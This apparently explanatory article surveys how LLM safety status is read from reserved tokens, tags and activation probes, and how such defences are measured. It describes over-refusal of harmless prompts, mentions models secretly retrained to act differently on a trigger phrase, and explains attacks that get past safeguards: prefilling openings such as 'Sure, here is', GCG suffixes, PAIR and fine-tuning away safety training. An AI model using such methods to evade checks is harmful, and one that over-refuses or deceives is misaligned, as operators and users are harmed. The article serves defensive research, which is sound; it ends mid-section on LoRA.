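# Reading a language model's safety status from reserved tokens and internal activations

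## What a safety reading is and how its accuracy is measured

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers train it further to hold a conversation and to refuse requests that would help someone do harm. A refusal is usually obvious because the answer opens with an apology and then stops. But the text can be misleading. Models sometimes refuse harmless questions, and they can fully answer a harmful request that is cleverly disguised. A model that someone has secretly retrained may also seem ordinary until it receives a request that exposes the change. A safety reading is a number that should track such facts regardless of how the text looks. It is taken from the model's internal computation or from the probabilities the model gives to possible next words.

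Researchers build these readings in two main ways. They can train the model to signal through a token that has no other use or a bit built into its architecture. Alternatively, they can leave the model unchanged and fit a small classifier to its internal activations.

### Four kinds of safety status

The phrase "safety status" can mean four different things, and a good reading of one may be a poor reading of another.

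A safety reading can report whether a request is harmful. For example, "How to make a bomb" is harmful and "How to make a cake" is not. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) uses this pair in describing a guard model, which is a separate model that classifies other models' conversations. The Qwen Team trained the guard on such matched pairs so that it would not treat the word "make" as a sign of danger.

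*The answer is harmful.* This is separate from whether the request is harmful, since refusing a harmful request produces a harmless answer. An answer can also become harmful partway through. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), another guard model, has a policy that counts an answer as unsafe if it refuses first and then complies.

A refusal reading predicts whether the model is about to refuse. It is distinct from a harmfulness reading because a response can be neither harmful nor a refusal. For example, a model asked how to pick a neighbour's lock might give a paragraph on the history of locks. *WildGuard* (2024), an open moderation tool, therefore treats harm in the prompt, harm in the response and refusal as three tasks, each with its own label. The same distinction exists inside the model. *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* reports cases where the model refuses an instruction that its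 internal signal marks as harmless.

*The model itself is altered or deceptive.* This fact is about the model's weights, the billions of numbers learned in training, and it holds even while the model is answering a harmless request. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, took a chat model that gave harmful output on 1.5% of harmful test requests and trained it on 100 pairs of harmful instructions and harmful answers. After six training steps, it gave harmful output on 87.9% of the test requests. A deceptive model would behave well in testing but differently when, for example, a particular phrase appears in the prompt.

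### One message on its way through a model

Meta's documentation for the Llama models uses the example question "What is the capital of France?" The software first splits this question into tokens, the units a model works in. A token is often a whole word but sometimes a fragment. For example, Llama 3 has a single token for "Andrew" but splits "andrew" into "and" and "rew". Each token has a number in a vocabulary of about 128,000 entries.

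Next the software wraps the message in a chat template. The model receives the developer's instructions, the user's words and its own earlier answers as one continuous string, divided by tags (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026, *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*). In Meta's *Llama 3.1* template, a marker opens the text, a header containing the word "system" introduces the developer's instructions, and a header containing the word "user" introduces the question. An end-of-turn marker closes the question, and the string ends with a header containing the word "assistant".

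That last stretch of formatting is the assistant header, which is very important for safety readings. It marks where the user's turn ends and the answer begins. Hugging Face's guide *Chat templates* notes that without this cue, a model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it. The exact tokens differ between model families, and some older formats have only a closing tag after the user's message.

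Each layer of the model computes a list of numbers for every token, called the hidden state (or activation). Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, has 28 layers and 3,072 numbers in each list, so the seven tokens of the France question produce 196 lists, not counting those for the template. The hidden state at a given position depends only on that token and the ones before it. A reading taken at the assistant header can therefore reflect the whole request but none of the answer. A reading taken forty tokens into the answer can reflect the request and the answer so far.

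From the top layer's hidden state at the last position, the model computes a score *z* for every entry in the vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities:

p(t | context) = exp(z_t) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, so the probabilities add up to 1. After the France question, a token such as "The" or "Paris" will get most of the probability. The software picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the string, and runs the model again to get the next one.

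### Reading a token and reading a hidden state

Some entries in that vocabulary are never used to encode text. Llama 3's tokenizer sets aside 256 slots for special tokens. The version in PyTorch's *Source code for torchtune.modules.tokenizers._tiktoken* names eleven of them, such as the end-of-turn marker, and fills the other 245 with numbered dummies, called reserved tokens. PyTorch warns users that typing a special token's name into a prompt does not produce the token, because this software encodes the characters as normal text. A developer can therefore train the model to produce a reserved token in some circumstance and be fairly sure that nothing else will trigger it.

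The reading is then p(t | context) for that token *t*, whether or not the model picks it. *A generative approach to LLM harmfulness detection with special red flag tokens* (Xhonneux, Dobre et al., 2025) trains models to flag harmful answers in this way, and counts a flag as raised when the token's probability passes 0.001 for two of the models and 0.01 for a third. These thresholds can be low because a token that has no place in ordinary text should normally get a far lower probability.

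The other place to read is the hidden state itself, with a linear probe. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, use the standard form, with *h* for the hidden state:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here *w* is a list of weights, one for each entry of *h*, and w·h is the sum of the entries of *h*, each multiplied by its weight. The number *b* shifts this sum up or down, and the sigmoid maps the result to a value between 0 and 1.

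Suppose a model's hidden states had only three numbers, and a probe had w = (1.5, 0.5, −2.0) and b = −0.5. If the hidden state at the last token of a request is h = (2.0, −1.0, 0.5), the weighted sum is 3.0 − 0.5 − 1.0 = 1.5. Adding b gives 1.0, and the sigmoid converts this to a probability of about 0.73. For a second request with h = (0.2, 1.0, 1.0), the weighted sum is 0.3 + 0.5 − 2.0 = −1.2. Adding b gives −1.7, and the probability is about 0.15. A real probe does the same calculation with thousands of numbers, which still takes very little computation compared with running the model.

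To set *w* and *b*, a researcher runs a few hundred or a few thousand labelled texts through the model, stores the hidden states, and adjusts *w* and *b* until the probabilities fit the labels as closely as possible. The model's own weights don't change. Guard models can use the same arithmetic. *HaloGuard 2.0* applies a linear classifier to a hidden state of 1,024 numbers at every position of the answer, so one pass gives a verdict for each partial answer. The classifier's weights all start at zero, so every text scores exactly 0.5 before training.

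A probe's layer, token position and labels all affect what it measures. Kirch and colleagues try single layers and also an average over all of them. *HARC* (2026), following earlier work, reads harmfulness from the last token of the user's instruction and refusal from the formatting that comes right after it. A jailbreak is a prompt worded or disguised so that the model complies with something it would otherwise refuse. Every request in Kirch and colleagues' data is harmful, and their labels record whether a jailbreak worked. Their probes therefore predict the model's behaviour, and their scores should not be read as measures of harmfulness.

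### Thresholds, error rates and AUROC

Using a probability to flag exchanges requires choosing a threshold. A reading at or above the threshold raises a flag, and any other exchange goes through. With a threshold of 0.5, the toy probe flags the request that scored 0.73, but with a threshold of 0.8 it flags neither request.

The true positive rate is the share of harmful cases that the reading flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Lowering the threshold can raise either rate but cannot reduce it. Suppose three harmful cases score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three harmless ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A threshold of 0.65 flags two of the harmful cases and none of the harmless ones. A threshold of 0.35 flags all three harmful cases but also one of the harmless ones.

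AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes performance across all thresholds in one number. It is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. The six scores above make nine pairs of one harmful and one harmless case. The harmful case scores higher in every pair except one, where it scores 0.4 and the harmless case scores 0.6, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

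The right threshold depends partly on how the people who labelled the test set defined harm. Qwen3Guard has a middle label, "controversial", which users can count as unsafe (strict mode) or as safe (loose mode). The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* scores both modes by F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that is high only when a classifier catches most harmful cases and most of its flags are right. On a test set called Aegis, the largest version scores 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On ToxicChat, the same model does better in loose mode, scoring 82.8 compared with 68.9 in strict mode. The people who labelled the two sets evidently drew the line between safe and unsafe in different places.

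Flagging or refusing harmless requests is called over-refusal. A standard test for it is XSTest, which has 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process, and 200 harmful ones for contrast. A model that refuses everything scores well on harmful prompts alone, so a fair test has to score both kinds. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) launched an index on 1 December 2026 that scores both, combining four public evaluations with the firm's own test of whether models still refuse under common attacks.

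All these figures describe the data they were measured on. When the data in use differ from the data used to fit the reading (distribution shift), the rates can change, usually for the worse.

### Why a good reading can still be mostly false alarms

A service might handle 1,000,000 exchanges, of which 100 are harmful. If its safety reading had a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, those rates would look excellent in a paper.

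The reading flags 95 of the 100 harmful exchanges and 0.1% of the 999,900 harmless ones, or about 1,000. Of the roughly 1,095 flagged exchanges, then, under 9% are harmful.

There is no trick in this, only the base rate, the share of cases that are harmful to begin with. Writing π for that share, the fraction of alarms that are right is

TPR × π / (TPR × π + FPR × (1 − π))

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. In a test set that is half harmful and half harmless, π is 0.5 and the same reading is right in 99.9% of its alarms. Researchers often balance their data like that, which is sensible for fitting a probe and misleading as a forecast of daily use. For half the alarms in the example to be right, the false positive rate would have to fall to roughly one in 10,500.

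A single AUROC figure is a poor guide for a busy service because it averages over thresholds that would raise too many false alarms to be usable. The true positive rate at a very low false positive rate is more useful. How low that rate must be depends on what an alarm triggers. A thousand false alarms in a million exchanges may be tolerable if each one only sends the exchange to a slower, better check, but not if each one closes someone's account.

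### Attack success rate

Resistance to deliberate attacks is usually measured by the attack success rate, because error rates on ordinary data don't cover people who are trying to get past the reading. Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, compute it as the number of unsafe responses divided by the number of unsafe prompts. When a reading guards the model, an attack has to avoid being flagged by the reading as well as being refused by the model. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore count an attack as successful only if it obtains harmful output without a refusal or a flag.

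Such percentages are often not comparable, because they depend heavily on how many tries the attacker gets. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026) allows 115 attempts per request (23 strategies in five variants each), and its broadest measure requires only one to succeed. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance, at least one of the 115 would succeed more than two thirds of the time. As a baseline, Struppek and colleagues therefore sent each request 115 times without any attack, and one version of DeepSeek-R1 produced harmful answers to 83% of the requests. The percentages also depend on the judge, which is normally another model. Struppek and colleagues count a success only if two different guard models agree on it, while Li and colleagues take a majority vote over nine runs of a single guard model.

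### Prefilling and shallow safety alignment

One attack deserves its own definition, because it goes for the exact spot where many readings sit. In prefilling, someone other than the model writes the start of the model's answer. Normally the model samples its first answer token given the request *x*, then the second given *x* and the first, and so on. With prefilling, the attacker fixes answer tokens 1 to *k*, and the model samples token *k*+1 given the request and those *k* tokens:

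y_(k+1) ~ P(· | x, ŷ_1, …, ŷ_k)

The hats mark the tokens that the attacker chose. A typical opening is "Sure, here is".

Prefilling began as an ordinary convenience. A programmer who wants structured data can start the answer with an opening bracket, and the model will continue in that format. Hugging Face's software has a setting for this, and Anthropic used to recommend the technique to its customers. Anthropic's newer models no longer allow it, according to the software vendor Agno's changelog, *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026). Anyone who runs an open-weight model, one whose weights are free to download, can always prefill its answers.

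Prefilling the start of a model's answer is a very effective attack. Li and colleagues found that persuasive text raised attack success on recent safety-trained models by 2.8 to 5.0 points when placed at the end of the user's message, and by 34.6 to 41.4 points when the same kind of text was placed after the assistant header, at the start of the answer. Struppek and colleagues found that all 50 open-weight models they tested were vulnerable to prefilling. The problem persists in the newest models. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports that this leading open-weight model complied with 0.3% of harmful requests when asked directly and with up to 99.4% after a prefilled opening.

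The classic explanation, which Qi and colleagues called shallow safety alignment in 2024, is that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of the answer. One Llama 2 chat model opened its replies to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. The researchers then took the base version of the model, which had no safety training, and started its answers with a refusal. With the best opening, its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. A few words of apology had nearly the same effect as safety training, because text that begins with an apology tends to continue as a refusal.

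Then they compared the two versions token by token along harmful answers, measuring how far safety training had moved the next-token probabilities from those of the raw model. The difference was large at the first few positions and small after that. This explains why prefilling works. The attacker supplies the opening tokens, so the model continues from positions where safety training changed its predictions very little. In their test, the attack success rate rose from near zero to over 50% as they fixed more tokens.

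Qi and colleagues suggest two reasons why training turns out this way. People who write example answers don't write ones that start helping with a crime and then refuse. In the later stage of training, where the model earns rewards for its own answers, a model that always opens with a refusal rarely produces a harmful opening, so it is rarely penalised for what would follow. They trained models on harmful openings that turn into refusals, which often helped. Other training defences help unevenly. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) cut the average success rate of prefilling attacks across five models from 49.6% to 21.7%, but the rate for one of them, Llama3-8B, stayed above 83%.

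Prefilling replaces the model's choice of tokens, but the model still computes hidden states and next-token probabilities at each of the attacker's tokens, so a safety reading can still be taken there. In their tests, Xhonneux and colleagues allow the reading to check the prefilled text along with the rest.

### What the attacker can reach

How much any of these numbers is worth depends on how much access the attacker has.

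*HARC* assumes an attacker who can only send prompts. The attacker can rephrase, disguise or repeat a request, spread it over several turns, or use a program to search for strange strings that happen to work. The company running the model sees every probability and hidden state, and can block an answer before it reaches the user.

Some services also let users prefill, which means writing the first words of the model's response. Xhonneux and colleagues call this a "gray box" setting, in which the user may also see the probabilities of ordinary tokens. The company can still take its readings, but the model may not have written the start of its response.

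In a fine-tuning service, customers upload data and the company trains a private copy of its model on it. An attacker with access to such a service can change the copy's weights without seeing them. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) notes that even harmless training data can weaken a model's refusals and that harmful data can do more damage. The company still hosts the copy and can take readings from it, but it built those readings for the original model.

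Anyone with the model's weights can do all of this and also switch the reading off. Struppek and colleagues point out that outside filters offer no protection once a model runs on the attacker's machine, and the same is true of a probe or flag that someone else was supposed to check. Xhonneux and colleagues exclude this case from their claims, since a harmful answer is just as usable with a flag on it.

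## Refusal tokens at the start of the answer

Normally, only the wording of a chat model's reply shows that it is refusing. *Thoughts on refusing harmful requests to large language models*, a short post by William_S (2023) published on the forum LessWrong on 19 January 2023, proposed making the decision explicit by training the model to write a special sequence before every apology. Software would remove the sequence before the user saw the reply and would never let users type it.

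The main benefit is measurement. Without a marker, anyone who wants to know how likely a model is to refuse has to sample many answers and sort them. With a marker made of tokens m_1 to m_n, the probability is a product that the model already computes:

p(marker | x) = p(m_1 | x) × p(m_2 | x, m_1) × … × p(m_n | x, m_1, …, m_(n−1))

Here *x* is the request together with its chat formatting. If the marker is a single reserved token, the product has one factor.

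An operator who refuses whenever the refusal token's probability passes a threshold also gets the same result each time a request is sent. If the model samples its words instead, it might refuse a request 99% of the time, but someone who sends that request 100 times would still have about a 63% chance of getting at least one answer.

William_S listed further uses for the marker. An operator could look for requests that the model answered despite a high probability of refusing, and for the users who send them. Forbidding the marker would turn off refusals for testers who need to know what the model can do without them, or for trusted users doing defensive work. Developers could train the model to give the same probability of refusing to differently worded versions of one request.

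Being able to forbid the marker is also the weakness, since anyone with unfiltered access to the model can do it. To address this, the post suggests continuing to train the model to refuse some requests even when the marker is absent. The marker's probability *p* is then a lower bound on the total chance of refusal. If the model refuses with probability *r* when it hasn't written the marker, the total is p + (1 − p)r. With p = 0.3 and r = 0.5, that is 0.65.

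One commenter, eva_, liked the idea of telling users when a response was a trained refusal, but thought it mattered little either way while the filters were so easy to bypass. A marker makes the model's decision easier to read but doesn't improve the decision itself.

### Training the model to choose between refusing and responding

In December 2024 Jain and colleagues turned much the same idea into a working method in *Refusal Tokens*. They start from ordinary training examples, each a request with a model answer. They put a "refuse" token in front of every answer that is a refusal and a "respond" token in front of every other answer, then fine-tune the model on the result in the usual way. For one example with request *x*, token *t* and answer *y*, training minimises

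−log p(t | x) − Σ_i log p(y_i | x, t, y_1, …, y_(i−1))

The first term is the loss of an ordinary classifier that sorts requests into two classes. The second trains the model to write an answer that fits the class it has just predicted. The model therefore classifies the request and answers it in one pass.

The experiments used Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model. The refusals came from CoCoNot, a dataset of requests that a model should decline and similar-looking ones that it should answer. After training, the operator can raise or lower the model's refusal rate while it runs. The usual alternative was to train several models on different proportions of refusals and keep the one that behaved as desired.

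"How do I hotwire a car?" is a borderline request because it might come from a thief or from someone locked out of an old van. Suppose the model gives the refuse token a probability of 0.30 and the respond token 0.70 (invented numbers). If the software samples between them, the user gets a refusal 30% of the time. If it instead refuses above a fixed threshold, the user always gets an answer at a threshold of 0.5 and always gets a refusal at 0.25. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.25 affects only requests whose refuse probability lies between those values. A request for a cake recipe, at 0.02, would still be answered, and a request for a bomb recipe, at 0.97, would still be refused.

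The operator can also shift the token's score before the software turns scores into probabilities. Adding β to the refuse token's score changes its probability from *p* to

p′ = p·e^β / (1 − p + p·e^β)

With β = 1, the refusal token's probability for the hotwiring request rises from 0.30 to 0.54, and with β = −1 it drops to 0.14. If the two tokens share all the probability and the software picks the likelier one, a shift of β is equivalent to a threshold of 1 / (1 + e^β), which is about 0.27 for β = 1. The two controls differ only when the software samples, because the choice of token is still random after the shift.

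### One token for each kind of refusal

A single threshold treats all refusals alike. William_S had already suggested two markers, one for refusals that are mostly about politeness, such as declining a racist joke, and one for requests that could cause serious harm. The operator might refuse when the probability of the first marker passes 50% or that of the second passes 1%. A threshold as low as 1% seems right for requests about bomb-making but much too strict for jokes. With these thresholds, a request that scored 5% on the first marker and 3% on the second would be refused, although the model would answer it more than nine times in ten if its response were simply sampled.

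Jain and colleagues trained a version with one token for each of CoCoNot's five categories. One category covers safety concerns, and the others cover incomplete requests, requests for things the model can't do, questions with no determinate answer, and questions that treat the model as a person. A companion app company could suppress the token for questions that treat the model as a person and leave the safety token unchanged.

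Later work looked at what this training does inside the model. *From Refusal Tokens to Refusal Control* (2026) takes a Llama 3 8B fine-tuned with category tokens and steers its refusals by changing its hidden states. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) summarises the result as showing that the categories have separable directions in the tuned model. A direction is a list of numbers that researchers can add to a hidden state to push the model towards a behaviour.

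A category signal can partly reflect how a model will word its refusal, at least in models without category tokens. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* describes earlier experiments on two standard chat models, Gemma-2-9B-IT and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with eleven refusal categories. Pushing the models' activations along any of the eleven category directions produced refusals about equally well, and the main difference was in how the models phrased them. The paper's own test gave Gemma prompts that ask a model to disclose its hidden instructions, and added a direction that separates harmful requests from normal ones. Content-safety vocabulary in the refusals rose from 2.55 to 10.37 words per 100, even though the prompts were no more dangerous than before. Random directions left it between 1.13 and 2.16.

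### What the token signals

The refuse token's probability indicates how likely the model is to refuse. In training, the token precedes refusals, whatever the reason, and four of the five CoCoNot categories have nothing to do with danger. For example, a model asked to describe a photo it never received should give the token a high probability. A high score on the single-token version therefore doesn't mean that a request is harmful, and a disguised harmful request may score low only because the disguise worked. The safety category's token comes closer to measuring harmfulness, but its training labels still record how the model should respond. Like any reading at the assistant header, the score reflects only the request.

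### When someone else fills the first position

Prefilling puts the attacker's words, such as "Sure, here is", where the refuse or respond token should go. The model continues from those words without generating either token, so the rest of the answer isn't conditioned on one. A company that runs the model can still compute the token's probability, which depends only on the text up to the header, and refuse before the model processes the attacker's opening. Checking only the output won't work, because the token doesn't appear there.

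A user can send an innocent request and put the harmful part in the prefilled opening of the answer. Checking the first-position score can miss this attack, because the score cannot reflect the prefilled text. Inserting the refuse token before that text may not help, since in training a refusal always followed the token, never an opening such as "Sure." The red flag token of Xhonneux and colleagues does not depend on one position, because the model can insert it anywhere in the answer.

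Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, which makes refusal harder to predict from the first token, even without an attacker. *First Token Matters* (2026) traces how words such as "Sorry" and "Okay" rank as candidates for the first token at successive layers of such a model. In the deep layers, affirmative words rise towards the top and refusal words sink, whether the model later refuses or gives harmful instructions. The opening word mostly just starts the reasoning. A token trained to signal refusal might do better than these ordinary words, but the model would still have to choose it before doing any reasoning.

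*ShallowDefend* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) places the decision slightly later for a similar reason. The model writes a short assessment of what the user wants, then a line with the word COMPLY or REFUSE, then the reply. The words are ordinary vocabulary, but a simple program can read them. The researchers build each training conversation from a request known to be harmful or benign, and reward the model when its last decision matches that label and an actual reply follows. Without the requirement for a reply, a model could earn the reward by writing REFUSE and stopping there.

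The researchers designed this format to counter attacks that spread a harmful request over several turns. On five sets of such attacks, the average share of safe replies from Llama 3.1 8B rose from 59.9% to 66.3% when they only prompted the model to use the format, and to 90.4% after training. For Qwen3-8B, the share rose from 46.1% to 71.8% with prompting and 93.4% after training. Most of the gain seems to come from the decision line. When the researchers dropped that line and kept the assessment (in a version trained with an outside judge), the share of safe replies fell on every set, and against attacks written by people it fell below that of the untrained model. When they forced the word REFUSE into the line, every reply was safe, even before training.

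Ma and colleagues found that overwriting the decision word could make replies safer or less safe, so anyone who can write COMPLY there gains some control, though training made the reply itself harder to manipulate. Their main tests replay scripted attacks that don't adapt to the defence. On attacks written by people, the trained Llama model still gave unsafe replies 41.5% of the time. Over-refusal on XSTest's harmless prompts also rose, from 10.0% to 20.4% for Llama and from 7.2% to 26.4% for Qwen. Setting a threshold on the decision word's probability, much as Jain and colleagues do for the refuse token, might reverse some of this increase.

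### Tags at the end of the answer

The verdict can also come after the answer. *Self-Guard* (2023), which predates Jain and colleagues' work, trained models to end every reply with a tag reading "harmful" or "harmless". A filter of fewer than ten lines of code removes the tag and, if it reads "harmful", replaces the reply with a stock message. The tag describes the answer itself, so a polite refusal of a terrible request should be tagged "harmless".

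In the first stage of training, the model learned to explain why a passage was harmful or harmless. In the second, it learned to add the tag to its own answers. Models trained only on the first stage never wrote the tag, even when instructed to. Training on both stages reduced the average attack success rate from 61.1% to 5.2% for one version of Vicuna, an early open chat model, and from 57.8% to 7.15% for the next. These averages cover nine well-known jailbreaks and a plain request.

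The results were much weaker on a broader set of jailbreaks collected from the internet, where the attack success rate on the older model fell only from 56.1% to 38.2%. Most of the attacks that still worked were on topics that OpenAI's rules restricted but that aren't necessarily harmful, such as financial advice, where the rate was 87%, compared with 6% for malware. Training on more examples of the restricted topics lowered the average to 8.6%, so a model can be trained to use the tag for policies that restrict more than harmful content.

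The researchers acknowledge that the protection depends entirely on the tag. An attacker can bypass it by getting the model to write "harmless" after a harmful answer. They suggested replacing the two words with secret codes, so that an attacker wouldn't know which tag to aim for. Codes such as 1234 and 5678 worked as well as the original words against the usual jailbreaks, but that result doesn't show that they would stop an attacker who targets the tag.

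In *STShield*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) cut the tag to one token, "safe" or "harm", placed after the token that ends the answer. If the answer stops without an end token, the software adds one before reading the verdict, so an attacker who writes the opening of the answer doesn't fill the verdict's position. To prepare the model for attacks, they repeatedly altered the numerical form of harmful requests until the model tended both to comply and to call its answer safe, then trained it on the correct verdict.

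Against AmpleGCG, a program that generates strange strings to attach to requests, this cut attack success from 100% to 30% on Vicuna-13B and to 12% on Llama 2 7B. One other attack succeeded slightly more often against the defended Llama model than against the undefended one, 10% compared with 6%. The training labels may also be unreliable, because a harmful request was labeled "harm" if the answer lacked stock phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot". The headline success rates use the same test, so a vague or useless answer without such a phrase would count as harmful in both the labels and the results.

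The extra token adds between 0.01 and 0.03 seconds to replies that took under two seconds, because the model reuses the computation it has already done. Chat services usually show an answer as the model writes it, so a verdict at the end comes after the user has read the text. The tag offers protection only if the service holds back the whole answer until the model has finished, which delays the user more than generating the token does.

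## The red flag token, which can appear anywhere in the answer

In February 2025, Xhonneux and colleagues proposed the red flag token, which can appear anywhere in an answer, whereas the refuse token comes at the start and the tags of Self-Guard and STShield come at the end. They take an unused reserved token from a model's vocabulary and train the model to make it likely wherever an answer is harmful or about to become harmful. The training aims to leave the rest of the model's output unchanged. Because the flag concerns the answer, a model can still flag what it is writing after a jailbreak has pushed it into complying.

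### Three losses

The training needs harmful answers, which safety-trained models seldom write. To get them, Xhonneux and colleagues edited each model's activations to remove the direction that drives refusals. They then generated 32 answers to each request in the training set of HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, and kept the model's original refusals. Their harmless examples were 5,000 instructions from Alpaca, a public dataset.

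For each harmful request *x* with answer *y*, the software draws a position *i* in the answer. The flag loss is then

L_flag = −Σ_(j=k to i) log p(flag | x, y_1, …, y_(j−1))

This is cross-entropy, the usual loss for training a model to predict a token, applied to the flag at every position from a minimum *k* up to *i*. Without it, the flag would keep the near-zero probability of an unused token.

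The other two losses hold the model in place. Both use the KL divergence, which measures how far one set of next-token probabilities *P* has moved from another set *Q*:

D_KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ_t P(t) log(P(t) / Q(t))

Here *P* comes from the model being trained and *Q* from a frozen copy of the original. The divergence is zero when *P* and *Q* give every token the same probability.

The after-flag loss applies to the part of the harmful answer after the flag. The software inserts the flag at position *i* and compares the trained model's predictions after that point with the original model's predictions for the same text without the flag. This keeps the flag from disrupting the answer, for instance by making the model write nonsense or switch abruptly to a refusal. Because the model continues as it would have without the flag, the answer is no safer, and someone else has to stop it.

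The harmless-chat loss makes the same comparison on ordinary conversations. It protects the model's general abilities and keeps the flag out of harmless answers. It penalizes false flags much more than small changes of wording. Suppose the original model gives the flag a probability of one in 100 million at some point in a cake recipe, and the trained model gives it 1%. That adds about 0.13 to the divergence. Moving one percentage point of probability between two ordinary words that each had 30% would add only about 0.0003.

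Training minimises a weighted sum:

L = 3·L_flag + 1·D_after + 8·D_harmless

Nothing in this sum rewards the model for writing the harmful answer itself, so developers can add the method to ordinary safety training. It also requires a much smaller change than refusal training does, because it adds one token to the answer instead of replacing the whole answer.

### Where the flag goes

The researchers tried drawing the position *i* uniformly over the answer and settled on a geometric distribution, which favours early positions:

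P(i = k + n) = q(1 − q)^n

With a geometric draw and q = 0.05 (an invented value), the flag loss would cover 20 positions on average, compared with about 100 for a uniform draw over a 200-token answer. The geometric draw leaves more of each answer to the after-flag loss, which keeps the text close to the original.

Applying the flag loss at every position up to *i* gave better results than applying it only at position *i*. However, the model then learns to output the flag immediately after the assistant header, where the flag can depend only on the request. This also makes the flag more likely in refusals, since they follow the same harmful requests.

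The minimum offset *k* addresses this. With k = 16, the flag loss ignores the first 16 tokens of the answer, so the model has some text on which to base the flag. The researchers used that setting for Mistral and no offset for Phi-3.5. For Llama, their published tables list 0 in one version and 16 in another. The difference affects interpretation because a flag trained from the first token partly measures how harmful the request is.

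Half the time, when computing the after-flag loss, the software hides the request and the earlier part of the answer, leaving only the flag visible to the model. This should make the flag more informative, because the model still has to predict how the answer continues and can do so only if the flag's internal representation carries some information about what came before.

### Reading the probability instead of waiting for the token

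Reading the flag's probability directly is more reliable than waiting for the model to write the flag. If the probability is 0.001 at each token of a 200-token answer, reading it directly flags the answer every time. The chance that the model writes the flag at least once is only 1 − 0.999^200, or about 18%. An operator who waited for the flag would therefore miss most such answers, and an attacker could ask again until one went through unflagged.

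Xhonneux and colleagues therefore compare the flag's probability with a threshold at every position and count the answer as flagged if the probability exceeds the threshold at any of them. They also considered adding a constant to the flag's score so that the model would write it more often, which works for refuse tokens. They chose the threshold because it was simpler and worked well, and it also leaves the sampled text unchanged.

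Taking the highest value over a whole answer makes false alarms more likely as answers get longer. If each token of a harmless answer had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of passing the threshold, a 200-token answer would raise a false alarm about 2% of the time and a 1,000-token answer almost 10% of the time. Real tokens aren't independent, but a threshold chosen on short answers could still be too low for long ones.

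### Results under attack

The experiments used three small open-weight models, Llama-3.2-3B, Mistral v3 and Phi-3.5. The flag's threshold was 0.001 for Llama and Phi and 0.01 for Mistral. The researchers attacked each model with 159 harmful requests from HarmBench's test set and measured false alarms on 159 harmless ones. Of the harmless requests, 119 came from ordinary chats and 40 imitated HarmBench's phrasing. A defence succeeded if GPT-4o judged that the model had refused, or if the flag passed its threshold.

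The flagged models scored about as well as the originals on general benchmarks. For comparison, the researchers ran adversarial training, which teaches a model to refuse under simulated attacks. It lowered the score on the harmless prompts by about 4%, a sign of over-refusal.

In the prefilling test, the attacker began the model's answer with one of HarmBench's stock affirmative openings, and the flag caught nearly every attack on all three models. Adversarial training did much worse on Llama, which mostly failed to refuse after an affirmative opening. The flag has an advantage here because the model can give it a high probability even while continuing the harmful answer.

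The reading in this test covered the attacker's opening of the answer as well as the model's own words. This is fair because a real operator can do the same, but it makes the test easier because the reading can start at the first position of the answer, where the model has seen only a plainly harmful request.

This probably explains why a fixed-position token did about as well. The researchers adapted Jain and colleagues' refusal token by training the same flag to appear only at the start of the answer. This version was slightly worse on every attack, with a larger gap on GCG, a suffix search. Letting the flag appear anywhere therefore added little on these tests, and much of the detection could have come from the request alone. A harmless request with a harmful opening would separate the two designs better.

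Repeated sampling also failed almost completely against the flag. The attacker drew up to 16 answers per request with fairly high randomness, stopping when HarmBench's classifier judged one harmful. An attacker who kept sampling until a harmful answer escaped the flag would be harder to stop, and this procedure doesn't seem to test that case.

The flag did very well against PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request until the target complies. It did less well against GCG, which uses the model's weights to search for a string that makes an affirmative opening likely when added to the request. The flag still improved on the undefended models, but Xhonneux and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't defend very well against attackers with full access to the weights. GCG in this form isn't designed to suppress the flag, and an attacker who added that goal to the search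 would presumably do better.

The flag worked well in long conversations, although every training example had only one request and one answer. The researchers took 50 harmless chats of different lengths and appended each of 50 harmful requests to them, with and without a prefilled opening. The flag's probability did not decline as the conversations grew, up to about 2,000 tokens. In one example, a user asks about a picket line and a Californian climate law, then asks how to build a bomb. The probability stays low through the earlier answers and rises sharply once the harmful answer begins.

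These results are an uncertain guide to performance in daily use. The success rates combine refusals with flags, so they overstate what the flag does alone. The harmless set is far too small to measure the false positive rates that matter to a busy service. Even if none of the 159 harmless prompts raised a flag, the true rate could be nearly 2%, or nearly 20,000 false alarms per million harmless exchanges. Because the thresholds differ tenfold between models, an operator would have to set a new one for each model, and probably again after each update.

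### Restoring the flag after fine-tuning

The floating flag clearly outperformed the fixed one when an attacker had fine-tuned the model. In this test, the attacker uses a company's fine-tuning service to remove the model's safety training, and the company wants a flag that works on the resulting copy.

The defence relies on LoRA, a way of fine-tuning a model through a small set of added weights. Instead of changing a weight matrix *W* directly, LoRA leaves it fixed and learns two thin matrices *A* and *B*, whose product it adds:

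W′ = W + (α/r)·B·A

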